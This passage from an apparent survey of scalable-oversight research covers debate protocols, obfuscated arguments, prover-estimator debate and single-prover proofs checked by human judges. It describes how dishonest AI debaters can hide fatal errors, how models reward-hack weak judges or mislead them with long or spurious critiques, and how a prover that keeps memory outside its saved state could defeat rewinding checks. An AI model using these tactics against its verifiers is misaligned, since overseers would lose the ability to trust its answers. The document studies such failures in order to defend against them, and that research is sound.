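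This proof relativises, unlike the proof that a single prover can reach PSPACE. Suppose Alice chooses whether a new train line runs at night, Bob chooses whether it runs underground, and φ is a transit planner's verdict on the result. The planner only has to judge one of four designs that could exist, whereas the sum-check protocol would also require verdicts on impossible designs. The proof doesn't turn φ into a polynomial, so φ can contain any question a person can answer.

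However, the theorem assumes perfect play. With 30 variables, the game can end in more than a billion ways. The judge examines only one of these endings, but a debater may have to consider them all to choose its first move. Irving and colleagues' result therefore applies to debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Cross-examination

Alice can exploit the fact that Bob pursues only one part of her argument. Suppose she claims there are five primes between 0 and 10, three of them between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. She lists 2, 3 and 5 if Bob challenges the first part, and 5 and 7 if he challenges the second. Either answer is defensible, but together they count 5 twice.

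To prevent this, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues introduced cross-examination in *Writeup*, an account of research at OpenAI in late 2019. Bob may question a copy of Alice from earlier in the debate, which has not seen what he later challenged. The copy must say whether "between 0 and 5" includes 5 without knowing which answer would help Alice. If Alice is a language model, developers can produce this copy by removing the later messages from the model's input.

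Cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, where witnesses can be exponentially long. Alice cannot write out a witness of that length, but Bob and the judge can ask separate copies of her about single entries. No copy knows what the others have said, so she can stay consistent only by fixing the whole witness in advance. If the witness contains an error, Bob points to the few entries that conflict, and the judge asks about them. This result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

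### Obfuscated arguments

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges, using physics problems that were hard for the judges. *Debate update* (2020) reports that the team found and fixed several ways to cheat. For instance, if a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% will look better than an honest opponent 98% of the time. The team therefore scored probabilities by a rule that gives the highest average score to honest ones.

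Even after all the fixes, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem.

A test can show that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors. If an odd number *n* is prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. For 8,051 the remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 is not prime. Repeated squaring makes this test fast even for very large numbers.

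Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime anyway. A composite number has a factor no larger than its square root, so she only has to rule out factors from 2 to 89. She claims there are none from 2 to 23, none from 24 to 45, none from 46 to 67 and none from 68 to 89. Bob knows from the test that at least one of these claims is false. He could find the factor 83 by trying every number, but this would be hopeless for RSA-2048, the 617-digit number in Barnes and Christiano's version of the example. If he challenges an interval at random and it contains no factor, everything Alice says from then on is true. She can make this argument without knowing where the factor is either.

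The example depends on factoring being hard. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still stated that there was no known polynomial-time algorithm for it, and RSA encryption relies on this difficulty. But a fast factoring algorithm would not remove the problem, because Barnes and Christiano also showed how to build obfuscated arguments from logic alone. Let P be a false statement, and let Q be a statement that both debaters consider about 50% likely. Alice replaces P with two claims:

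Q ⇒ P

(Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P

The two claims together imply P, so they cannot both be true. The first is false if Q is true, and the second is false if Q is false. Neither debater knows whether Q is true, so neither knows which claim to attack. Alice can then split each claim the same way. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false, and each has about a 0.1% chance of being that one.

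The same method works in ordinary language. To defend the false claim that a night train will pay for itself, Alice might say that 10,000 people will use it every night, and that it will pay for itself if they do. Both claims sound reasonable, and Bob may be sure that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which claim is false.

An honest argument can look the same to the judge. A true conclusion may also rest on 1,024 steps that all have to be right, and a dishonest Bob can insist that one of them is wrong without saying which. Any step the judge checks will almost always be correct even if Alice is dishonest.

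Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could probably tell the difference in the prime number example. An honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find but mistakes in the proof of a primality test are not, so failing to find a mistake is good evidence that there is none. They found no such explanation for their physics problems, which involved icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In one of their honest arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the right side.

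They concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only conclusions whose arguments are either short enough to check in full or robust enough to hold despite several errors. In terms of complexity classes, this reduces debate from PSPACE to MA, a version of NP in which the verifier may use randomness. The loss is serious because experts often know things through experience and pattern recognition. They may be right to be 90% confident in an answer and still be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could follow step by step.

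Barnes and Christiano expected iterated amplification to have the same problem, even without a dishonest debater. If H asks whether each interval contains a factor, X will answer "no" every time and nearly always be right. H will then wrongly conclude that the number is prime. The discussion under their post describes the general case as a decomposition that includes questions the model cannot answer. H cannot always tell such a decomposition from a good one without expanding the whole tree of questions. Recursive reward modelling probably has this problem too, for instance when a user asks an assistant to check each part of a program for security holes and the assistant cannot find the only one.

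### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided obfuscated arguments by giving up recursion. Their method, doubly-efficient debate, has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of her reasoning. Wherever a step needs human judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, using at most one human judgement.

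Every step of Alice's argument must be small enough for a person to judge, and Bob can check them all, so Alice cannot hide an error in a question that nobody can answer. If the argument has T steps, an honest debater needs computing time roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a long contract, Alice would justify every passage, Bob would dispute one, and a lawyer would read only the disputed passage. After training, users run the debate without human judges and trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

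Another version allows for people who disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of people would say it has a clear flaw. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people and compares the result with her prediction.

Small errors in many such predictions could add up, so the theorem requires the final result to be insensitive to them. If no predicted probability is off by more than ε, the probability of the final answer may change by at most *K*ε. The number of human answers needed then grows with *K*², not with the length of the argument. But the constant factor is so large that, with the values in the paper, even *K* = 1 would require millions of answers to settle one dispute. The theorem therefore describes how the number of answers grows, not how many a practical system would need.

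The main limitation is that Alice has to write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post on the same research, explains why this may be infeasible. An AI system may solve a problem quickly with rules of thumb that it learned from an enormous amount of text, while an argument that people can judge takes far longer. Suppose the system needs 10,000 steps, and justifying each one to a person takes 10,000 more, so the full argument has 100 million steps. If Alice wrote only the 10,000 short steps and then expanded the one that Bob disputed, she would write 20,000. But Bob would have to know which step to dispute, and the obfuscated argument problem would return.

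The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of subproblem her argument depends on, by giving her a similar one in which he has planted a solution. In the prime number example, he could multiply two large primes and ask which interval contains a factor of the product. If Alice could not answer, there would be little reason to trust her assurances about the original intervals. The post presents this as a partial approach and gives examples where it works and where it fails.

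### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate restores recursion without requiring Bob, the estimator, to find the flaw in an argument by Alice, the prover. Alice divides a claim into subclaims. Bob only estimates how probable they are, and Alice then has to show where his probabilities are wrong.

A 2025 preprint introduced the protocol, but its definition of stability made its main theorem wrong. Three of the present authors found and corrected the error. In the corrected version of July 2026, the designers choose a constant ρ, and the debate goes through *d* levels of subclaims.

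At the start, Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. A random draw with Bob's probability produces a yes or a no. Alice earns 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if it matches her answer. Each round then has five steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability *p* for the current claim is too low (*s* = 1), too high (*s* = −1) or about right (*s* = 0).
2. She divides the claim into *q* subclaims. A fixed rule determines whether the claim is true from the answers to the subclaims.
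3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities selects one combination, and the rule turns it into an outcome of 1 for true or 0 for false. Alice earns *s* × (outcome − *p*)/ρᵏ, where *k* is the number of levels left, and Bob loses the same amount.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round, with the probability that Bob has just given it.

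At the bottom level, a human judgement replaces the random draw, and Alice earns *s* × (judgement − *p*). The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so the human judgement counts most.

### What makes an argument stable

An honest Alice can rely on this protocol only if her argument is stable. Let *z* be the correct answers to the subclaims. Suppose random answers *z*′ replace them, and each one differs from the correct answer with probability at most ε. The division into subclaims is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such *z*′,

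P(the rule gives a different result for *z*′ than for *z*) ≤ ρε.

The definition limits only each answer's own probability of being wrong, so the errors may depend on one another in any way. The 2025 preprint's mistaken definition used conditional probabilities instead.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. Suppose 40 of 60 trials support the drug. Someone who overturned ten of those 40 at random would give each supporting trial a 1/4 chance of being overturned, but would always remove the majority. An error probability of 1/4 in each supporting trial can therefore lead to an error probability of 1 in the conclusion, so ρ must be at least 4.

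ρ need not be larger than 4. If each of the 40 answers is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of errors is at most 40ε, so the probability of ten or more errors is at most 40ε/10 = 4ε. But if the conclusion required all 60 trials to support the drug, a single error would overturn it, and ρ would be 60.

The drug example also shows why stability protects an honest Alice. Set ρ = 4 and *d* = 1, so that the debate goes from the main claim to the trials and then to a human judgement of one trial. Alice correctly says that most trials support the drug. An honest Bob gives this a probability of 100%, while a dishonest one says 20%. Alice's average earnings are:

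| Bob's behaviour | Start | Round on the trials | Human judgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Lies about the claim, honest about the trials | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| Lies about both | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2125 |

If Bob tells the truth about the trials, they contradict his 20%, and Alice collects the difference. To avoid this, he has to claim there is an 80% chance that ten of the 40 supporting trials are wrong. That gives each of the 40 a 20% chance of being wrong, and Alice collects that difference when a person judges one of them. Either way, Bob loses more by lying than he gains.

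If the claim required all 60 trials to support the drug, and they did, a smaller lie would be enough. Bob would only have to pretend that one unknown trial was wrong, which changes each probability by about 1.3 percentage points. Alice would earn about 0.026 in total, less than the 0.0625 she earns from an honest Bob, so Bob would gain by lying.

### What the protocol guarantees

Now suppose that Alice is the dishonest one and claims that a composite number is prime. She divides the possible factors into four intervals and says that none contains a factor. Bob runs the primality test and gives her main claim a probability of zero, so she earns nothing at the start. He then says that exactly one interval contains a factor and that all four are equally likely, which is consistent with the zero he gave her main claim.

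Whichever interval Alice picks, Bob gives a 75% probability that it contains no factor. If she says this is too low, and a person can check the interval, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 one time in four, so her average gain over many such numbers is zero. She can gain on average only by locating factors better than chance, but Bob can use all of her abilities to form his estimates.

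Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two general results:

- **Completeness.** If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her division is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average by being honest, however powerful Bob is.
- **Soundness.** For any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who limits her average earnings to her rate of correct answers divided by ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small amount η. This holds even if her argument is unstable and nobody can answer the subclaims.

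The protocol therefore errs on the side of rejecting arguments. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, Alice cannot reliably win by defending it, but instability doesn't help her win when she defends a false claim.

In these guarantees, the bound on Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, *q*, because it includes a factor of 2^(3*q*). With three subclaims the factor is 512, but with 60 it exceeds 10⁵⁴. The drug trials illustrate stability well, but the guarantee would not be useful if Alice presented all 60 at once.

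Smaller divisions can still save a lot of work, because the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows with ρᵈ rather than with the size of the tree. If a claim depends on a majority of three subclaims and all three are true, ρ is 1.5. A tree with ten such levels has 59,049 claims at the bottom, while ρ¹⁰ is about 58.

Training must also reach an equilibrium of the game the theorem covers, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best response to it. The paper therefore recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. At this equilibrium, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, provided that, on nearly all questions, she can answer the subclaims and her arguments are stable. For the theorem to guarantee more than 95% correct answers with ρ = 4 and five levels, each condition may fail on only about one question in 400,000.

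The soundness proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will find him. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in practice. Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* is, according to its abstract, the first test of the full protocol, using reinforcement learning and language models on long texts. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory but, as their subtitle indicates, still encountered misaligned incentives.

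### Barnes's objection

When the preprint appeared in 2025, Barnes praised the technical work but said it did not solve her original examples. She had always seen the problem as one of completeness. Anyone can achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is harder to accept the honest arguments that resemble obfuscated ones.

A proof that a primality test works is unstable, because one wrong step ruins it, so the protocol treats it much like the false argument about intervals. Unlike in that argument, however, the debaters understand the mathematics well enough to tell quickly whether a given step is wrong. Barnes wanted a protocol that could detect this understanding and accept the proof.

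The protocol's developers agreed that they had not shown whether most questions have stable arguments. They replied that the protocol needs stable arguments to be useful, but not to be safe, because a dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument. They also argued that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports a claim, because a majority vote can be correct despite some errors. The judge would still need to know that the evidence is independent.

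Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. The 2026 paper suggests another way to avoid the problem. Debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and use prover-estimator debate only for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

### A simpler protocol and its limit

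In October 2026, four of the same researchers published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice says which subclaims are true, and Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them. His measure, fractional block sensitivity, is equivalent to the smallest ρ for which the argument is stable. If it exceeds the agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on that subclaim. He weights the choice so that, for any set of errors that would change the conclusion, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them.

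In the drug example, Bob picks one of the 40 trials that Alice says support the drug. If there is no majority, at least ten of those 40 claims must be wrong, so he has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a false one. Over five levels, his chance of following errors all the way down is at least 1/1,024. About 3,000 repetitions would expose Alice with roughly 95% probability. A full search of a tree with 60 branches at each level would cover more than 777 million claims.

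The new protocol works for each individual question, not only on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable. The protocol handles the prime number example in a single step. A claim that none of 60 intervals contains a factor has a sensitivity of 60, so Alice loses even though Bob does not know where the factor is. But she would also lose with an honest proof that had 60 essential steps.

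Li and colleagues prove that better rules alone cannot remove this limit. If human judgement is a black box, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρᵈ answers from it to find a flaw in a tree of subclaims, whatever protocol they use. Accepting the honest but unstable arguments that Barnes worries about would therefore require either much more checking or some knowledge of how human judgement works. The theorems also assume that the final human judgement is correct, so they do not protect against mistakes that people make consistently.

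### Experiments with human and AI judges

The newest experiment with human judges found that debate helped them but did not make them reliable. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. For comparison, other judges questioned a consultant, a single AI assigned to argue for one answer, correct or not.

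| Judge and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Single human judges improved significantly but ended only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The study included 507 human judgements across five experiments, so each comparison used far fewer. The results for AI judges were mixed, and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant. When similar AI judges discussed a case in a group, minorities with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected theirs.

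Debate may be more useful during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker model as its judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and rewards rose while accuracy fell. The researchers then had the same model play a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak as training continued, so developers would not need correct answers to know when to stop.

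The critic could cheat too, and in early runs it won almost every time by writing longer and longer critiques, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left less room for good explanations. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues from the same year, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

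The debates in both studies were short. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of up to 100 words, and Kenton and colleagues mostly used a single critique. The studies therefore provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments, which depend on having too many steps to check.

The abilities of the judge and the debaters also matter. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reported that debate improved on a consultant for three pairs of recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 as the debater with Opus 4.5 as the judge. All three judges were above the minimum ability the study had identified. According to Carro and colleagues, the same research found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

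Earlier experiments mostly used questions about long stories. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear gain from training models to debate, after a 2023 attempt produced no significant improvement. Other researchers found in 2023 and 2024 that debate helped judges when only the debaters could read the story, which gave the debaters an advantage in information but not in reasoning. When the judge had the same information, a 2024 study found no consistent improvement over letting the judge answer directly.

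## Proofs from one untrusted prover when the judge is human

Debate protects the judge only if one debater argues for the truth and can expose the other's lies. Chen and colleagues point out that this assumes both AI systems have the right incentives, they are equally able, and one of them is truthful. Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when developers do not know whether they can trust any model. Two copies of one model might share a goal, and then neither would expose the other. Both groups therefore looked for proofs that a single untrusted prover can give to a human judge.

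### Why no method works for every computation

In a proof from one untrusted prover, the prover reports the result of a long computation that consults an oracle, such as a human judge. The verifier should be able to check the result with far fewer questions to the oracle than the computation asks. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that no protocol can do this for every computation. ROM stands for "random oracle model", in which each answer is random and independent of the others. Their result holds even if the prover and verifier exchange many messages, and even if the protocol only has to withstand provers with limited computing power.

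*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes a hard case from drug discovery. Each row of a table is a molecule, each column is a laboratory test, and the prover claims that some molecule passes every test. A single failed test rules a molecule out, so a few random checks will probably miss the failure, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 contract clauses, and the results of the other tests don't help locate it.

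People's judgements are not random, so the theorem does not rule out efficient proofs about what people think. But it means a protocol has to assume something about the judgements or about the computation that uses them.

### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues assume that the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose a lawyer can judge whether a clause is fair, and a company accepts a contract of 1,000 clauses if at least 700 are fair. If only 590 are fair, a prover who wants the contract to pass must lie about at least 110 clauses. Because there are so many lies, the verifier doesn't have to find a particular one.

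Robustness is stricter than the stability that prover-estimator debate requires. Suppose a conclusion depends on only one of 60 subclaims. It is stable, because it is wrong only as often as that subclaim is, but it is not robust, because a single lie about that subclaim reverses it.

Robustness also depends on how close the contract is to the cut-off. If 695 clauses are fair, five lies are enough to make the contract pass. Chen and colleagues' definition requires the same tolerance for every possible input, which a rule with a cut-off can provide only if no contract ever comes close to the cut-off. Guan and colleagues require it only for the input in question. This is more realistic, but the verifier has to know that the contract is not near the cut-off before relying on the proof.

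### Commit, prove, spot-check

The simplest of Chen and colleagues' protocols for robust computations has three stages:

1. **Commit.** The prover runs the whole computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. It uses a cryptographic hash function to compress the list into a short string, which it sends to the verifier. The prover cannot feasibly find a different list that fits the same string.
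2. **Prove.** The prover shows that it knows a list matching the string, and that the computation, when it uses the answers on this list, asks exactly the listed questions and gives the claimed result. It does this with a short cryptographic proof of a type that Joe Kilian introduced in 1992.
3. **Spot-check.** The verifier picks random positions on the list. The prover reveals those entries, along with evidence that they match the string, and a person answers the same questions. The verifier accepts only if all the answers agree.

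The second stage can use methods that do not relativise, because the oracle's answers are now listed as ordinary data. Only the third stage requires human judgement.

Suppose a false claim can pass the second stage only if more than 10% of the listed answers are false. Each random check then misses the lies with a probability below 0.9, and the probability that eleven checks all miss them is less than

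0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31.

Eleven checks therefore catch the prover with a probability above two-thirds, whereas ten would fall just short. The number of checks depends on the fraction of false answers, not on the length of the list:

| Share of answers that must be false | Checks to catch the lie with probability 2/3 | Checks to catch it with probability 99% |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | 11 | 44 |
| More than 1% | 110 | 459 |
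| More than 0.1% | 1,099 | 4,603 |

The prover has to commit to its answers before the verifier chooses which ones to check. Otherwise it could wait to hear which eleven clauses the lawyer will read, tell the truth about those, put all 110 lies among the other 989, and pass every check.

Chen and colleagues also give a version that withstands provers with unlimited computing power. The prover sends checksums instead of a hash. These short summaries prevent it from switching between similar lists. When some questions depend on earlier answers, the number of human answers grows with the number of levels of dependence, and the verifier's running time grows with the size of the computation.

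### Answers the prover has to predict

In these theorems, the honest prover asks the oracle every question. If the oracle is a lawyer, the lawyer has to read the whole contract, which is the work the protocol is meant to save. A practical prover would have to predict the lawyer's answers, as Alice does in doubly-efficient debate.

An honest prover's predictions are sometimes wrong, and a lawyer may answer the same question differently on different days. Robustness protects the result from a few such errors, but the spot-check fails if it finds even one mismatch. If an honest prover's answers differ from the lawyer's on 5% of clauses, all eleven checks succeed only 57% of the time.

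The verifier could allow some mismatches, but would then need more checks. With 100 checks and up to seven mismatches allowed, this honest prover would pass 87% of the time, and one that lied in 10% of its answers would pass 21% of the time. The number of checks still doesn't depend on the contract's length, but it is nine times as high as in the simple calculation. It rises further as the honest error rate approaches the share of lies that the verifier has to detect.

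### Databases and signed answers

If the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, the computation does not have to be robust, and the verifier needs only one answer from the oracle. In Chen and colleagues' protocol for this case, the prover commits to two polynomials, G for the questions and F for the answers, and proves the rest of the computation as before. The verifier picks a random point *u*, and the prover reveals G(*u*) and F(*u*). The verifier then asks the oracle G(*u*) and compares the reply with F(*u*). If even one of the prover's answers was false, F differs from the polynomial that gives the oracle's replies to G. Both have low degree, so they agree at very few points, and the verifier will almost certainly notice the difference.

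This works for a database but not for a transit planner, because the extra points represent impossible designs that the planner cannot score. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. A model of the planner's judgement might be able to answer the extra questions, but the proof would then certify that the result agrees with the model rather than with the planner.

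Chiesa and colleagues propose a method that needs neither a robust computation nor an honest opponent. The oracle adds a digital signature to each answer, which others can check but cannot forge. The prover then shows that it holds correctly signed answers that lead to the claimed result. For example, a physician could sign a series of judgements about an employee's medical records. Without seeing the records, the employer could confirm that the employee is fit to work at heights.

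The employer has to trust the physician to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key secret. The method also saves time only for the employer, because the physician still has to make every judgement.

### Rewinding the prover

Making a prover commit to its answers stops it from adapting them to the verifier's questions. Guan and colleagues instead prevent this by saving an AI model's state and restoring it later, which erases everything the model has seen since the save. Developers can do this when they run the model on their own machine.

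In a rewindable interactive proof, the prover works out the answers but does not send them. The verifier saves the prover's state and asks for one answer, then restores the saved state and asks for another. Each reply can depend only on the saved state and the current question, so the prover's possible replies are fixed, as if it had written them down in advance. This resembles cross-examination in debate, where one debater questions an earlier copy of the other.

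The list encodes the whole computation, including the oracle's answers. Any two valid encodings differ in many places, so the verifier can confirm that the steps are consistent by reading a small part of the list. The verifier then recovers a random sample of the oracle's answers and checks them as before.

Suppose the computation has an input of *n* bits, an output of *m* bits and S steps, and is ε-robust on the input in question. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the main theorem gives these costs:

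| | Cost |
|---|---|
| One-time preparation by the verifier | *n* + *m* + S |
| Verifier's time for each proof | *n* + *m* + 1/ε |
| Verifier's questions to the oracle | 1/ε |
| Prover's time | *n* + *m* + S + 1/ε |

The prover does little more work than it takes to run the computation, and the verifier's work on each proof does not grow with S, apart from logarithmic factors. A false claim passes with probability at most 1/3, and repeating the check lowers that probability.

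The guarantee holds only if the prover has no memory outside the saved state. A model that can write to a file or leave a message for another system could record the first question and adapt its later replies. The verifier must therefore block such channels, including many of the tools that make AI agents useful. The verifier must also control the machine that runs the model, which a developer could do but a customer using the model over the internet could not.

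The method uses no cryptography and withstands provers with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues consider this important because AI is bringing growing scrutiny to assumptions about which problems are hard. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published AI-generated arguments that the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, is false. Other researchers then showed that, if those results are correct, there is a faster algorithm for a problem whose difficulty protects much of today's encryption.

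Avoiding cryptography can also save time. On a computation without an oracle, a rewindable prover ran about twice as fast as the prover of Flock, an advanced cryptographic proof system.

### An experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a small image classifier modelled on the judge in Irving and colleagues' 2018 debate experiment. It guesses the digit from only six pixels of an image and is right about 59% of the time. The computation runs the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and outputs whether a majority of the guesses are a particular digit.

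The researchers varied the number of guesses from 2⁸ to 2²⁶, which is about 67 million. They set the probability of accepting a false claim below one in a trillion. The table gives median results, with times as multiples of the time needed to run the computation directly:

| Oracle calls in the computation | Oracle calls by the verifier | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ (256) | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
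| 2²⁰ (about 1 million) | 76 | 3.97 | 64.8 |
| 2²⁴ (about 17 million) | 78 | 0.39 | 59.2 |
| 2²⁶ (about 67 million) | 80 | 0.12 | 58.8 |

The verifier made about 76 calls at every size because the robustness hardly changed. Typically, about 30% of the guesses had to be wrong to reverse the result. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth of the time of direct evaluation, and the prover took about 60 times as long.

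These times make the verifier look worse than it would with a human judge. The researchers had computed the classifier's guesses in advance, so direct evaluation only had to look them up. If a person took one minute for each judgement, 67 million judgements would take 128 years without a break, whereas 80 would take 80 minutes.

But the classifier is a poor stand-in for a person. It always gives the same answer to the same question, and the prover can look up all of its answers, so the experiment avoids the problem of predicting human judgement. The researchers also chose 50 images on which the majority was clear and picked the pixels at random, whereas in the debate experiment the debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

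The task did not need a prover either. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many guesses on its own. A proof becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose its next questions.

### When the person does the checking

In all these protocols, human judgement defines the correct answer and a program is the verifier. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the verifier is instead a fallible human reviewer who carries out a series of checks.

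For example, suppose a model proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. They pick a requirement at random, ask the model for the relevant entries, and compare them with the original records. If any check fails, the organiser rejects the schedule.

Each passed check adds to the evidence for the claim. Let *q* be the highest probability with which a correctly performed check would pass a false claim, whatever the model says, and let *c* be the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes the check with a probability of at most

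*q*′ = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The evidence score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/*q*′. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ. The paper proves that this limits the probability of accepting a false claim to δ, even if the model adapts its replies to earlier questions.

For a true claim to be accepted, in every round the model has to supply an adequate reply and the person has to perform the check correctly. If these happen with probabilities of at least *a* and *c*, the probability of accepting a true claim after K rounds is at least (*ac*)ᴷ. K also can't exceed the number of rounds the person can manage.

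These conditions are hard to meet for the schedule. If it violates only one of its 100 requirements, a random check has a 1% chance of picking that one, so *q* is 0.99. With *c* = 0.9 and δ = 5%, the organiser needs 332 passed checks. Even if the model's replies are always adequate, the guaranteed probability of accepting a schedule with no conflicts is then practically zero. Checking every requirement twice would work better, because it takes 200 checks and finds the conflict 99% of the time if the organiser's mistakes are independent.

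The method works better when a single check can reveal an error anywhere in the work. Suppose a model claims that multiplying the matrices A and B gives C. Freivalds' test compares A(B*r*) with C*r* for a random list *r* of zeros and ones. This takes much less work than multiplying the matrices, and a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2. If a person performs each test correctly about 99% of the time, a wrong product passes all five of five tests with probability at most 3.3%. In the paper's example, someone who spends the same total effort multiplying the matrices directly makes a mistake 6.2% of the time. These error rates are assumptions, not measurements of human performance.

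The paper's simulations used AI models as both prover and verifier. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to 198 graduate-level science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1% of the answers. This rose to 9.1% when Sonnet was told that its verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep its defence convincing, though the difference could be due to chance. Haiku did not use the prescribed checks or the evidence score, so the simulations do not test the theorems.

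The guarantees also apply only to claims that are either true or false and that come with evidence the person can check. The paper excludes preferences, creative work and contested judgements, as well as claims about what a computer program does on every possible input. The organiser could use the method to check whether two sessions overlap, but not whether the programme is interesting.

### Which judgements are robust

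Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust. Their introductory example, a legal contract in which every passage must be correct, is not robust, because one bad clause makes the claim false and the prover needs only one lie to hide it. The same is true of a program that must have no security holes or a proof that must have no wrong steps.

One suggestion is that many tasks could become robust through redundancy, for example by putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered human mistakes but much less against a prover that chooses where to lie. If five people judge each of 1,000 clauses, there are 5,000 answers, and the prover can hide a bad clause by changing three of the five answers about it. The verifier would have to check about 1,500 answers to catch this with a probability of two-thirds, whereas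 one person could read every clause once with only 1,000 checks.

Judgements that combine a lot of evidence, such as whether most trials support a drug or whether passengers clearly prefer one of two transit plans, are more likely to be robust. But a verifier could often make these judgements by taking a sample, without a proof from an AI system.

Proofs from a single prover are most useful when a computation is robust to a few wrong human judgements but its result can't be predicted from a sample of them. Suppose a program uses 100,000 human ratings of journeys to design a timetable, then simulates a year of traffic and reports whether delays stay below a limit. A few wrong ratings might not change the result, but nobody could predict it from a sample of ratings without running the program. The prover could run the program and prove that it had done so correctly, and people would check only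 a few ratings. Someone would still have to show that the result is robust, which might be as hard as running the program.

The verifier in this example knows which program the prover should run. Chen and colleagues assume this throughout, so their verifier has the instructions for the computation and lacks only the resources to carry them out. They list tasks that people do not know how to do, and so cannot give the verifier instructions for, as an open problem.

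## How the two families differ

Amplification and recursive reward modelling help the overseer judge, while debate and single-prover proofs make false claims hard to defend. The differences are easiest to see when every method is applied to the same task, such as checking the legal contract that Brown-Cohen and colleagues used to illustrate how much work oversight takes. Suppose a company will sign a contract of 1,024 clauses only if at least 700 are fair. An AI system reports that 700 are fair, but a lawyer who read them all would find only 590.

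### One contract, five ways to check it

If we count one human judgement each time the lawyer reads a clause, combines a few answers or gives a verdict, reading the whole contract takes 1,024 judgements.

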